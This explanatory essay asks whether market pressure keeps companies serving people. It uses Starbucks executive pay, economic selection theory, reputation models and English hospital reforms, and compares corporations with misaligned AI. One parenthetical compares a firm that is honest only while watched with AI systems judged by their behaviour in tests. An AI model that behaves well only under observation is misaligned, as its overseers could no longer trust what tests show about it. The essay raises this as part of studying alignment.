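# Do markets keep companies serving people? Corporations as optimisers and what they suggest about misaligned AI

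## In what sense does a company have goals, and when are they misaligned?

Companies sell goods or services, usually to make a profit for their owners. Profit is not the same as human welfare, but most companies spend most of their time supplying things that people are glad to have. The usual explanation is that customers can refuse to pay. Economists have argued since Adam Smith about how much this explains. More recently, the question has also interested people who study artificial intelligence, because they worry about powerful systems that pursue the wrong goals, and companies look like an existing example.

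Whether a company's goal is the wrong one depends on what the goal is, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### One coffee chain, four goals

The American coffee chain Starbucks says its mission is to be "the premier purveyor of the finest coffee in the world" and to nurture the human spirit. It also publishes six promises, to employees, customers, farmers, communities, the environment and shareholders, and only the one to shareholders mentions financial returns. Brian Niccol, who became chief executive in September 2024, announced the current wording of the mission four months later in Starbucks' *Message from Brian*. So managers write the mission and can rewrite it. The mission also sets no priorities, so it doesn't help a manager who has to choose between paying farmers more and paying shareholders more.

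Pay is a better guide to what the managers pursue. Starbucks' *2026 Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before their annual vote, sets out the bonus scheme. In fiscal 2025, 35% of a top executive's target bonus depended on revenue, 40% on operating income (roughly, profit before interest and tax), and 25% on the directors' view of individual performance. Revenue reached 97.8% of its target, so executives received 85% of the revenue portion. Operating income reached only 76.8% of its target, so they received nothing for it. The company's mission counted towards individual performance, which the directors judged partly on promoting "belonging, joy, and sustainability". Every top executive on the plan scored 100% on individual performance, so this portion created no differences in their pay. The total payout was 54.8% of the target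 bonus.

Longer-term share awards depend on sales at existing cafés and on earnings per share, and are adjusted by up to a quarter in either direction based on how well shareholders did compared with those of other companies. A special grant pays nothing unless managers cut operating expenses by at least $800 million over two years. Managers presumably care about other things too, such as their reputations and colleagues, but the pay formula would be a better guide to their next decision than the mission.

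Starbucks's owners disagree about how it should be run. In 2023 a group of investors that included New York State's comptroller and the union-affiliated SOC Investment Group won a vote that forced an outside audit of the company's dealings with its union. The board then created a committee to oversee labour relations, but dissolved it in November 2025. The investors responded by campaigning to unseat two directors, but shareholders re-elected the whole board in March 2026 (TradingPedia, *Starbucks Board Wins as Investors Reject Labor Push*, 2026). Meanwhile, Florida SBA (2026), which invests Florida's public pension money, was pushing in the opposite direction, objecting to demographic measures in executive bonuses. By August, a shareholder group wanted Niccol to stop serving as both CEO and chair (Randall, *Why these Starbucks investors want the firm to split CEO and chair*, 2026).

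These investors had very different complaints, but each appealed to financial return. The pro-labour investors' letter, which Grogan-Fenn (2026) quotes in *Starbucks’ Shareholder Showdown*, warned of "jeopardizing long-term shareholder value", and the Florida board asked for bonuses that encourage "lasting value creation". They may have been sincere, or they may just have used the language that wins shareholder votes. Either way, financial return is the one goal that no shareholder argues against.

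Markets also reward companies, and Starbucks faces two of them. Coffee drinkers reward better coffee or a shorter queue, while investors reward news that future profits will be higher than they had thought. The two can diverge within a single evening. In October 2026 the company announced that quarterly sales at existing cafés had risen 7.2%, against the 6% that analysts expected, and that earnings per share had also beaten forecasts. The shares fell almost 2%, as the Associated Press reported in *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* (2026). Total revenue was slightly lower than expected, and management predicted a 1% fall for the next year where analysts had forecast a 1% rise. Nobody can be sure which number moved the price, but happier customers weren't enough to raise it. A month earlier the company had closed 250 North American cafés to concentrate on the most profitable ones,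 and a café can close for earning too little even if it pleases all its regulars.

### Why the goals differ, and why "optimiser" still fits

Some of the gap between managers and owners is a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who has their own goals and whose work the principal can't fully observe. The standard remedy is a contract that makes the agent's interests resemble the principal's, such as the Starbucks pay formula. But a contract that brings managers' interests closer to those of owners can also move them further from everyone else's. The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) complains in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that paying executives in shares gives them "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern". He has in mind the drug and fossil-fuel companies whose executives might otherwise have restrained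 them.

An organisation may not be able to maximise anything. Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations decide, argued that they lack the time and information to find the best option, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Richard Cyert and James March built on this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which described the company as a coalition. Sales staff want full shelves, the finance department wants small inventories, the factory wants long steady runs, and the coalition never settles on one objective. It bargains, attends to one target at a time, and lowers a target after a bad spell. Something similar happened at Starbucks. Operating income was $5.47 billion in fiscal 2024, and the directors set the next year's bonus target at $4.83 billion, explaining that the turnaround would cost money. That is a good reason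 for a lower target, but a pure maximiser would not need a target at all.

A more political objection is that talk of a company's goals hides the people who have them. A reader quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) called corporations "merely puppets", tools that the rich use to get richer.

A company can still be called an optimiser, as long as the word doesn't imply a mind. An optimiser is a system that design or selection steers towards a high score on some measure. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and the AI policy researcher Avital Balwit use a similar practical test. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it by its goals, so a robot is an agent while it works and a lump of metal once it is sent for scrap. Starbucks meets this test. Pay, shareholder votes and the share price all push it towards profit, and someone who knew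 only that could have predicted the café closures without knowing anything about Niccol's feelings.

Selection also pushes companies toward profit, because firms that earn more tend to survive and grow whatever anyone in them intends, as the economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950. The essay *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* adds that this pressure rises with size. A small firm mostly reflects its founders, while a firm that wants to expand has to compete with rivals that pursue only money. The essay goes too far in claiming that rivals will crush any company with "a shred of humanity in its heart", and it partly concedes this by allowing that some founders keep control as their firms grow and that other firms last for years in quiet niches. A company could fairly be described as an optimiser that aims roughly at profit, with a lot of slack.

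The comparison with AI came from this picture. In late 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described a world run for "non-human entities with non-human goals", meaning corporations. A forum discussion from the same period, *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), described the corporation as an AI with people for components. The idea reached a large audience in December 2017, when BuzzFeed News published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* by another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang. Chiang (2017) wrote that the runaway machine Silicon Valley feared looked a great deal like Silicon Valley's own companies. The blogger Scott Alexander answered a month later in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). The AI researcher Katja Grace later used the comparison to question whether misaligned AI must end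 in catastrophe.

### Misaligned with whom?

An optimiser is misaligned when the measure that guides it differs from what the people it affects want. Those people want different things, so we have to specify whom it is misaligned with. A company can be misaligned with its owners, its customers, or everyone its actions affect, and it can be misaligned with one of these groups but not another.

Korinek and Balwit draw the main distinction, between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to third parties, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everybody it affects. In their example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network. The system works, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If this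 dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got something he didn't want. If he finds out and carries on, social alignment has failed, because the same software now does what its operator wants but harms other people.

A company's owners are roughly in Mark's position. Customers don't operate the company and are only one of the groups it affects, but they are the group that can withhold the money. A recent Starbucks case shows that a company can serve one group while being misaligned with others. Starbucks agreed to pay $38.9 million for breaking a New York City law that entitles fast-food workers to predictable schedules. Cunningham adds in a Reuters report, *Starbucks pourrait négliger les risques de conflits sociaux*, that two firms that advise shareholders saw labour conflict as a financial risk. On scheduling, then, the company was misaligned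 with its workers and the city, and arguably with its owners, while customers still got their coffee.

"Misaligned with society" needs a careful definition, because society seldom has a single view. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule short of dictatorship can reliably turn individual preferences into one consistent ranking of all the options. They therefore say a system violates social alignment only when it goes against a ranking people do agree on, for instance that saving lives is better than not saving them. Taking customers from a rival hurts the rival, but most societies accept that kind of harm as long as consumers benefit and nobody breaks the law.

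Four more terms do a lot of work in arguments about companies, and coffee will serve for all of them.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Sales at existing cafés are an imperfect proxy for how well the cafés serve people. In fiscal 2025, Starbucks' customers made 2% fewer purchases and spent 1% more on each, but the sales measure shows only the combined fall of 1%.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction, such as the noise of a delivery van that wakes the neighbours at five in the morning, or the smell of fresh coffee.

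Economists use "rent" to mean income above what was needed to get a service supplied. If the only café past airport security would stay open at $4 a cup but charges $7, the extra $3 is rent. The airport may then collect much of that $3 through the café's lease.

A good's end use is the purpose for which a person wants it at the end of a chain of trades. The farmer, the exporter, the roaster and the café can all be satisfied with their deals, but the beans have an end use only because somebody wants to drink the coffee.

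### Why a bad goal might do little harm

Suppose a cup of coffee is worth $6 to a commuter, costs $4 to supply and sells for $5. Each side gains a dollar, whatever the seller's motives. If a founder who loves coffee is replaced by one who cares only about money, or about humiliating a competitor, the commuter still won't buy the cup unless it seems worth its price. The greedier founder has more reason to find out what commuters like. This is the strongest form of the case that markets restrain companies. It rests on customer dependence, a company's need for people who pay it voluntarily, and on exit, the customer's freedom to go to a rival or buy nothing. The resulting pressure is market discipline. If it works well enough, people will be better off for a company's existence even if the company's goal is quite wrong by human standards.

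The opposing worry is that companies benefit people only under certain circumstances, which can change. Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* raises the possibility that profit-seeking closely matched human benefit for many years, without ever being the same thing, until companies grew strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves.

The commuter example shows how profit could diverge from serving people. A commuter who can't tell good coffee from bad until after paying may hand over $5 for a cup worth $3, and one with no other café in reach may find the price rising to $5.99. The harm may also fall on others. If each cup does $3 of damage to the neighbours, buyer and seller will still trade for their joint gain of $2. *Corporations seem evil* defends profit only if externalities are correctly priced, and concedes in a footnote that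 this is a big "if".

The remaining possibility is that the firm's income doesn't come from customers. A firm can get its income from subsidies, from fraud, or by taking money from trades between people who never chose to deal with it. The commuter can still walk past such a firm, but doing so doesn't reduce its income.

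## How does the need for paying customers constrain a company?

A café that depends on its customers' money has to please at least some of them. It is harder to say how this affects what the café does. Bad cafés may go out of business, managers may get worried when they see customers leaving, or a good reputation may be too profitable to throw away. Each of these can happen without the others, and they fail in different circumstances.

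### Selection

Going out of business doesn't depend on anybody making a good decision. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one of the roads has petrol stations. The travellers don't know which, but an economist who does can predict that before long everyone still moving will be on that road. Those drivers were lucky, though we might call them wise. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can start up again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

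Firms that stop making a profit disappear, whatever their motives. Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* that Alchian made this argument in response to two economists who disagreed about whether businessmen really do the cost calculations in textbooks. Alchian thought the answer didn't matter. If wages rise, firms that already used fewer workers per machine gain a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. This is the result the textbooks predict, and it can happen even if every businessman truthfully tells a survey that he hasn't adjusted his workforce.

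The same reasoning applies to customers. If ten café owners choose their beans by whim, the cafés that happen to serve what commuters like will tend to be the ones still open in five years. But this process selects for income, so it favours good service only where good service brings in income. If firms got their income from government subsidies instead, most of the surviving firms would be those that were good at getting subsidies.

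Alchian acknowledged that this proves little. A firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible, and it earns that profit by doing better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. If every café in town serves stale coffee, the one with the least stale coffee prospers, and customers gain little until somebody opens a better café. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of later work, makes the same point that selection can only act on behaviour that somebody is already trying.

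Luck can also keep a company in business for a long time. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So lasting a century doesn't show that a company has served anyone well, unless we also know how many companies started and what risks they took.

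Luck can even make selection work against the most skilled firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a journal's special issue, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and on luck that tends to persist and is occasionally extreme. Over time, outstanding results increasingly come from luck, and the most skilled firms lose out. The model shows that this can happen, but doesn't measure how often it does.

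In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing that economists could safely assume that firms maximise profit, because firms that didn't would lose the resources they needed to continue. The best-known reply was Winter's 1964 doctoral dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. As Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization*, Winter objected that selection works only if firms' behaviour persists. If a firm's conduct this year were unrelated to its conduct next year, closing this year's worst performers would not raise next year's average. Alchian assumed this persistence without arguing for it, since each of his drivers keeps to one road. If they chose again at random at every junction, a driver who found petrol in the morning would be no more likely than anyone else to find it in the afternoon.

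Good conduct also has to spread, either because successful firms grow or because others copy them. Alchian's answer was that imitation plays the role in an economy that heredity plays in biology. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, partly because copying spares them a decision they might have to defend later. But they can only copy what they can see, and they may not know which part of it worked. A café owner might copy a successful rival's lighting when customers actually go there for the coffee. Levallois reports that Alchian later told a critic, the economist Edith Penrose, that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy. That doesn't answer Winter's objection, because any selection process needs persistence, whether or not it is compared to biology.

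Winter also separated a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, and this turns out to matter a good deal. In his model, profitable firms grow and loss-making ones shrink until the survivors break even. Tokumaru shows that the survivors can follow quite different rules, provided that the rules lead to the same action at the price where the market settles. One café might work out its best price every month, while another just adds 25% to its costs. If a cup costs $4, and the best price happens to be $5, both charge $5 and selection can't separate them. They may part ways only when the price of beans changes. The same is true of honesty. A café that never cheats and a café that never cheats while customers are paying attention will look identical for as long as customers pay attention. (People who choose between AI systems by how they behave in tests have a similar problem.)

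Winter (2016) wrote in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman never mentioned. Blume and Easley give two examples. As some firms grow, they change prices and therefore which firms are profitable, so inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. And a firm that maximises the expected value of what it pays its owners will limit the cash it keeps, so eventually a run of bad luck bankrupts it. More cautious firms can outlive it, since selection favours survival and profit is only a proxy for that.

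Penrose also objected, as Tokumaru reports, that firms facing uncertainty try to change the conditions that cause it. This may be the most awkward objection for anyone who relies on markets to restrain companies, because a large enough firm can change the conditions that, in Alchian's account, determine which firms survive.

### Leaving and complaining

Bankruptcy is also slow. A café can keep serving customers at a loss for years before it closes. Managers who see revenue fall may act much sooner, and most everyday market discipline probably comes from this.

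In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared exit, when customers leave, with voice, when they complain. Leaving is easy when customers have an alternative, and it costs the firm money, but managers learn very little from it. Starbucks managers couldn't tell from the fall in purchases alone whether to fix the prices, the queues or the drinks. Complaints usually show what to fix, but complaining takes effort, and a firm that loses no money from complaints may ignore them.

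Making it easier for customers to leave does not always put more pressure on a company to improve. Hirschman's doubts began with the Nigerian railways, which ran badly in the 1960s even though lorries were taking their business, including the haulage of peanuts to ports some 800 miles away. He suggested two reasons why competition hadn't forced the railways to improve. They could fall back on public money, so their managers didn't fear losing revenue. And the lorries had taken away the customers who cared most about decent service, who would have made the most trouble if they'd had to keep using the trains.

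When any firm's quality slips, the customers who mind most tend to notice first, and they will be the first to leave if a better rival is within reach. Managers then lose some revenue and their best critics. If the lost revenue is small, or the firm gets its money elsewhere, they may welcome the drop in complaints.

Hirschman thought that a firm recovers best when it has a mixture of alert and inert customers, so he didn't conclude that firms should lock their customers in. Alert customers warn the firm by leaving, and the inert ones who stay give it the money and time to fix the problem. If every customer left a café after the first bad cup, it would close before anyone had repaired the grinder. The inert customers also benefit from the alert ones, because the café brews the same coffee for everyone and has to brew it well enough to keep those who would leave. This protects inert customers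 only while the seller has to treat both groups alike. A seller can avoid doing so by, for example, adding a hidden charge that only inattentive people pay.

Exit also puts little pressure on companies when each gains as many customers as it loses. Suppose two cafés are equally bad, and each month 100 disgusted customers leave each one for the other. Both managers see steady sales and conclude that all is well. Like Alchian's loafing runners, the cafés can survive despite performing badly because neither has a better rival. Hirschman worried that this sort of competition might keep people switching between firms in search of an improvement that none of them offered, when they might have achieved something by complaining.

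### What a good name is worth

Leaving or complaining doesn't help the commuter who has already paid $5 for a cup worth $3. The café's wish to sell another cup tomorrow might have protected the commuter. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that wish is strong enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that courts would not enforce promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, so only the loss of future sales could deter cheating.

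In a simplified version of their argument, a roaster sells subscriptions to fine coffee and earns a margin of *m* dollars a year on each subscriber. It could fill the bags with ordinary beans and save a further *D* dollars a year. In any year in which it cheats, with probability *d*, the subscribers find out and all leave for good. The interest rate is *r*.

A year of cheating gains the roaster *D*. It also puts all the later margins at risk. An endless stream of *m* dollars a year, starting next year, is worth *m*/*r* today, just as $100 in the bank at 5% yields $5 a year for ever. The roaster loses that stream with probability *d*, so the expected cost of cheating is *d* × *m*/*r*. Honesty pays when this cost is at least as large as the gain:

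*d* × *m*/*r* ≥ *D*, which is the same as *m* ≥ *rD*/*d*.

A roaster who gets away with cheating faces the same choice a year later, so the condition also applies to a plan to keep cheating for as long as possible.

Suppose the cheaper beans save $20 a year per subscriber and the interest rate is 5%. If subscribers always find out within the year, a margin of $1 a year is enough to keep the roaster honest, because $1 a year for ever is worth $20 today. The margin has to be $10 if they have a 10% chance of finding out each year, and $50 if the chance is 2%. Few people would pay an extra $50, two and a half times what the cheating saves, to be sure of their beans, so they would probably settle for ordinary coffee.

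Reputation therefore depends heavily on buyers detecting cheating. It works well for the taste of a hamburger, but badly for a food additive that does harm twenty years later. In their main model, Klein and Leffler assume that all buyers learn of any cheating by the next period, and they note that worse communication would raise the margin needed to deter it. They also note that the relevant interest rate is the rate over the time between purchases. For something people buy every ten years, such as a mattress, 5% a year compounds to about 63%. If cheating saves $20 on each mattress, the margin needed rises from $1 for yearly purchases to nearly $13, even with certain detection, unless other buyers hear about the cheating sooner. A restaurant chain shortens the time between purchases, because a driver who will never pass one branch again may pass another next week, and can punish the whole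 chain by not stopping.

Reputation also depends on the margin itself, which can be eliminated by the same competition that makes it easy for customers to leave. If rivals bid the price down until it only just covers the cost of fine beans, *m* is zero and the condition fails however good detection is. A roaster with no profit to lose may as well take the $20. Klein and Leffler reached this result even with perfect communication among buyers. Buyers who understand the situation expect cheating, so they pay only for the quality they can check before buying, and the better product disappears even though people would have paid for it.

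Klein and Leffler argue that new firms don't undercut such a margin because sensible buyers distrust a price too low to keep the seller honest. New firms compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if the firm cheats and loses its reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign, or a carpet cut to fit one shop. They do this until the margin pays only a normal return on that spending. On this view, an expensive advertisement can be useful to buyers even if it contains no facts about the product, because it shows that the firm expects to be selling for long enough to earn the money back.

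This theory is ingenious, and it explains some things that otherwise look like waste. But it requires buyers to know roughly what a product costs to make and how much a firm has invested in its brand name. Klein and Leffler concede that buyers don't know this accurately, and suggest that they rely on crude rules learned from experience. They cite 1978 figures showing that unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. They take this to mean that parents pay for assurance where a bad pill would matter most. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if brands had frightened parents into overpaying for identical pills.

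The argument makes rent harder to identify. The airport café's extra $3 may be pure rent, but if the café would use worse beans without it, part of the $3 is what customers pay to keep the quality up. Outsiders can't easily tell how much, and a company with few rivals has a strong incentive to exaggerate that part.

For some goods, no realistic profit margin is enough to keep a seller honest. Klein and Leffler give the example of money, which costs almost nothing to print, so a dishonest issuer could expand its output enormously before anyone noticed. They think this is why governments usually supply it. They also don't claim that reputation is always the best remedy. A warranty may cost less where a court can cheaply measure quality, and a legal minimum standard may cost less where cheating is very profitable.

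### Conduct that buyers don't see or don't mind

All of this pressure comes from buyers, so it applies only to conduct that they can observe, at least eventually, and that they care about enough to buy elsewhere. Suppose the roaster saves its $20 by pouring waste into a river. Its subscribers may read about it in the newspaper and go on drinking the coffee, which tastes the same. The formula depends on the chance that bad conduct ends sales, and for harm to strangers that chance can be close to zero even when everybody knows. Some customers do boycott polluters, and a company has to take notice when enough of them do. But the people living by the river have no purchases to withhold, so they depend on the sympathy of coffee drinkers.

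The need for paying customers doesn't change a company's motives, so the company can be relied on to serve them well only while doing so is profitable. Klein and Leffler consider a firm whose closing date is known to everybody. In its last year it has no future sales to lose, so no profit margin gives it a reason to stay honest, and buyers will pay only for quality they can check. The firm then has no reputation to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Reputation works only because buyers seldom know when a firm will close, but managers sometimes do. A coffee roaster who has privately decided to retire at Christmas can sell ordinary beans at the full price all autumn to subscribers who trust the name because it has never let them down.

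## How strong is this constraint in practice?

Researchers can't randomly assign competitors to companies, so most of the evidence on market discipline comes from laws and reforms that put more pressure on some firms than on others. The evidence that competition keeps managers careful with their owners' money is fairly encouraging. Whether customers get something better seems to depend a lot on what they can see.

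### Managers who want a quiet life

A manager with secure profits can let costs creep up and avoid arguments about wages. In the United States in the 1980s, such a manager had to worry about a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys the company against the managers' wishes and usually replaces them. Thirty states then passed laws that made these takeovers harder. The laws protected companies incorporated in the state, wherever they did business. Because the states acted in different years, *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) could compare newly protected firms with firms not yet protected.

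After the anti-takeover laws passed, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition but didn't change significantly in competitive ones. The firms that did worse spent more on inputs, wages and overheads, which looks more like managers avoiding hard bargaining than expanding their firms for their own benefit. Managers apparently couldn't relax where customers could easily go elsewhere, even when takeovers were less of a threat.

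This is evidence about alignment with owners, and other people may have seen it differently. For example, an employee who got a raise because the boss disliked confrontation probably didn't see the raise as a failure of discipline.

The result is also less secure than it once looked. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) showed that the effect of a state's takeover law depended on the state's other laws, court rulings and the defences firms already had. Accounting for these factors substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies that used such laws as natural experiments.

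For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers question managers at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and score how the firms handled things such as targets and promotions. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Most countries also had a long tail of extremely badly managed firms. Bloom and Van Reenen calculated that weak competition and the practice in some family firms of handing control to the eldest son together accounted for about half of this tail.

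A survey like this can't prove that competition improves management. But the most obvious form of reverse causation, in which well-managed firms drive their rivals out of business, would produce the opposite pattern, with good management where competition is weak.

Competition could raise average management quality by making managers try harder or by shrinking the firms whose managers don't. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen looked for the second effect, selection, in a 2012 draft, *Management as a Technology?*, using a later round of the survey that covered more than 8,000 firms in 20 countries. Better-managed firms tended to be larger and to grow faster, and this link was stronger where there was more competition. The United States had the highest average score, and they attribute around 30% of its lead to stronger selection.

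### Two experiments with English hospitals

England has twice introduced competition between hospitals, even though the state owns most of them and patients pay nothing. The two attempts used different rules and had very different results.

The first attempt began in 1991, when local health authorities stopped running hospitals and started buying care from them, and the hospitals competed for contracts. Propper (2018) writes in *Competition in health care* that these contracts covered prices and the number of treatments, but hardly any aspect of quality except waiting times. There were no comparable figures on the quality of care at different hospitals.

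*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) measured hospital quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died, and competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. It also made use of changes in policy, as the government promoted competition until 1995, then lost enthusiasm, and discouraged it after 1997. Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the improvement from better medical technology.

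However, Propper and colleagues found in the version published in 2008 that waiting times fell. So hospitals did respond to their customers, the health authorities, which mainly wanted more operations and shorter queues. Hospitals with many rivals worked hardest on both. But a hospital could save money on emergency care without losing business, because people having heart attacks go wherever the ambulance takes them. The researchers point out that planned treatments, where a hospital could lose business, may have improved enough to raise quality overall, but their data can't show whether this happened.

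In the second attempt, in 2006, family doctors had to start offering patients a choice of hospitals, usually four or five, and the government published information about waiting times and later about quality. The government also set the price of each treatment, so a hospital earned more by attracting more patients but couldn't attract them with a discount.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared about 160 hospitals before and after this reform. They reasoned that a right to choose would change little for a hospital with no rivals nearby, so any effect of competition should be larger where patients had alternatives. They measured market concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and a quarter for four hospitals of equal size.

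Before the reform, death rates were higher in areas with more competition, as in the 1990s, but afterwards they were lower in those areas. A hospital whose concentration index was 10% lower had 2.46% fewer heart-attack deaths, or about three fewer per thousand heart-attack patients. That is roughly one fewer death a year at an average hospital. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and spending didn't rise. The researchers found no effect on long waits or on infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA.

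The final version appeared in 2013. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and the lives saved were worth almost $500 million in 2007 alone. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) studied the same reform separately and also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster where competition was stronger.

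### Why the sign changed

The usual explanation is that buyers can see price more easily than quality. Suppose two hospitals each charge £5,000 for an operation, and one of them can save £200 per operation by having fewer nurses on duty at night. If hospitals set their own prices, it can offer the operation to the health authority for £4,800. The authority notices the discount at once, but may never learn that more patients die. The other hospital has to match the price or risk losing the contract, so it cuts its night nursing staff too.

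If the government fixes the price at £5,000, the first hospital can still keep the £200, but it can't attract patients by lowering its price. It has to offer them something better. If an operation costs the hospital £4,500, it makes £500 on each extra patient, so it has a reason to attract more.

This also fits the condition for an honest reputation, since hospitals in the 1990s had almost no chance of losing contracts because of worse emergency care. But the two reforms differed in more than price. The second also gave patients choices, published more information, let some hospitals keep their surpluses and brought in private clinics. The comparison therefore supports the explanation but can't separate it from these other changes, and Propper acknowledges that nobody can yet say how much each part contributed.

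American evidence is mostly consistent with this. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices, and several studies have found that its heart-attack patients are more likely to survive where hospitals have more rivals. But one well-known study of Los Angeles found that competition for Medicare patients raised death rates, while competition for patients of managed-care insurers, which negotiate prices, lowered them. A fixed price evidently isn't enough by itself to ensure that competition improves care.

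### When nobody wants the extra customer

The £5,000 example assumed that an extra patient was worth having. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, wrote down what happens otherwise. In their model a hospital chooses both its quality and its waiting time. Looking at quality alone, it keeps improving until

(*p* − *c*) × *n* + *b* = *k*.

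Here *p* is the fixed price and *c* is the cost of treating one more patient. A small improvement in quality attracts *n* extra patients and costs *k* to provide. The last term, *b*, is the value that managers and staff put on better care for reasons other than current profit, including concern for their patients.

Competition increases the number of patients a hospital can attract by improving its care, because patients who hear of better care elsewhere can now go there. This gives the hospital a reason to improve if the price it is paid is above the cost of treating an extra patient. If the price is below that cost, the hospital loses money on each patient the improvement attracts, so competition gives it a reason to let quality slip.

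A hospital that cared only about profit (*b* = 0) would never get into this second position, because it wouldn't pay for an improvement whose only effect was to attract patients it would lose money on. The problem arises for hospitals whose staff give better care than the price covers. They could afford to do this while patients had to go to their local hospital, but not once the better care drew patients from the next town.

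Something like this may have happened to hip and knee replacements in England. Moscelli and colleagues measured quality by emergency readmissions within 28 days. After the 2006 reform, readmissions following a hip replacement rose by 0.57 percentage points more at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none. That is about a tenth of the pre-reform rate of 5.72%. For knees the difference was 0.30 points, on a base of 1.9%. Waiting times also got worse where there were more rivals. They found no effect for heart bypass operations. Their calculations, which they describe as back-of-the-envelope, suggest that hospitals were losing more money on hips and knees than on bypasses.

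This finding makes it hard to attribute the lives saved to customers' freedom to leave. Care got worse for hip patients, who can choose a hospital, but seems to have improved for heart-attack patients, who can't.

Competition for planned operations may improve emergency care by improving management. Propper describes a 2015 study by Bloom and others which used the fact that British governments avoid closing hospitals near marginal parliamentary seats, so some hospitals have more neighbours for reasons unrelated to their quality. Those hospitals were better managed, and better-managed hospitals had better clinical results and shorter waits. If good management extends across the whole hospital, emergency patients can benefit from competition for planned operations. Hospitals may also have moved staff and attention from loss-making planned operations to emergencies in the same department.

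The size of the benefit to emergency patients is still uncertain. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, re-examined the 2006 reform using nine years of records and adjusted more fully for the type of heart attack or stroke each patient had. Deaths after a hip fracture fell by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5%, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 1.22 points. Among 288,279 heart-attack patients, the estimate still pointed towards fewer deaths but was no longer statistically significant. The reform probably saved some lives, but fewer than the early studies suggested.

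Less competition doesn't seem to have helped either. Between 1997 and 2005, mergers cut the typical local market in England from seven hospitals to five. Propper reports that the merged hospitals showed no improvement in labour productivity, waiting times or clinical results over the following years, and that their finances got worse.

### Putting the grade in the window

If buyers overlook quality because they can't see it, showing it to them should help. Restaurant hygiene used to be the standard example. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had been scoring kitchens for years, but diners rarely saw the scores. In 1998 the county introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows.

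Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue began to depend on their grades. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. A cheap grade card seemed to have created effective market discipline by making kitchens compete on cleanliness.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader overturned the 20% figure in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using more data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness there was going to fall whatever restaurants did. They found the same apparent benefit when they applied the test to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their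 grading.

Diners may well have preferred restaurants with an A, and owners certainly had a reason to want one, but the evidence no longer shows that fewer people got sick. A score is only a proxy for a clean kitchen. It can rise because the cook scrubs the floor or because an inspector doesn't want to ruin a business over one point.

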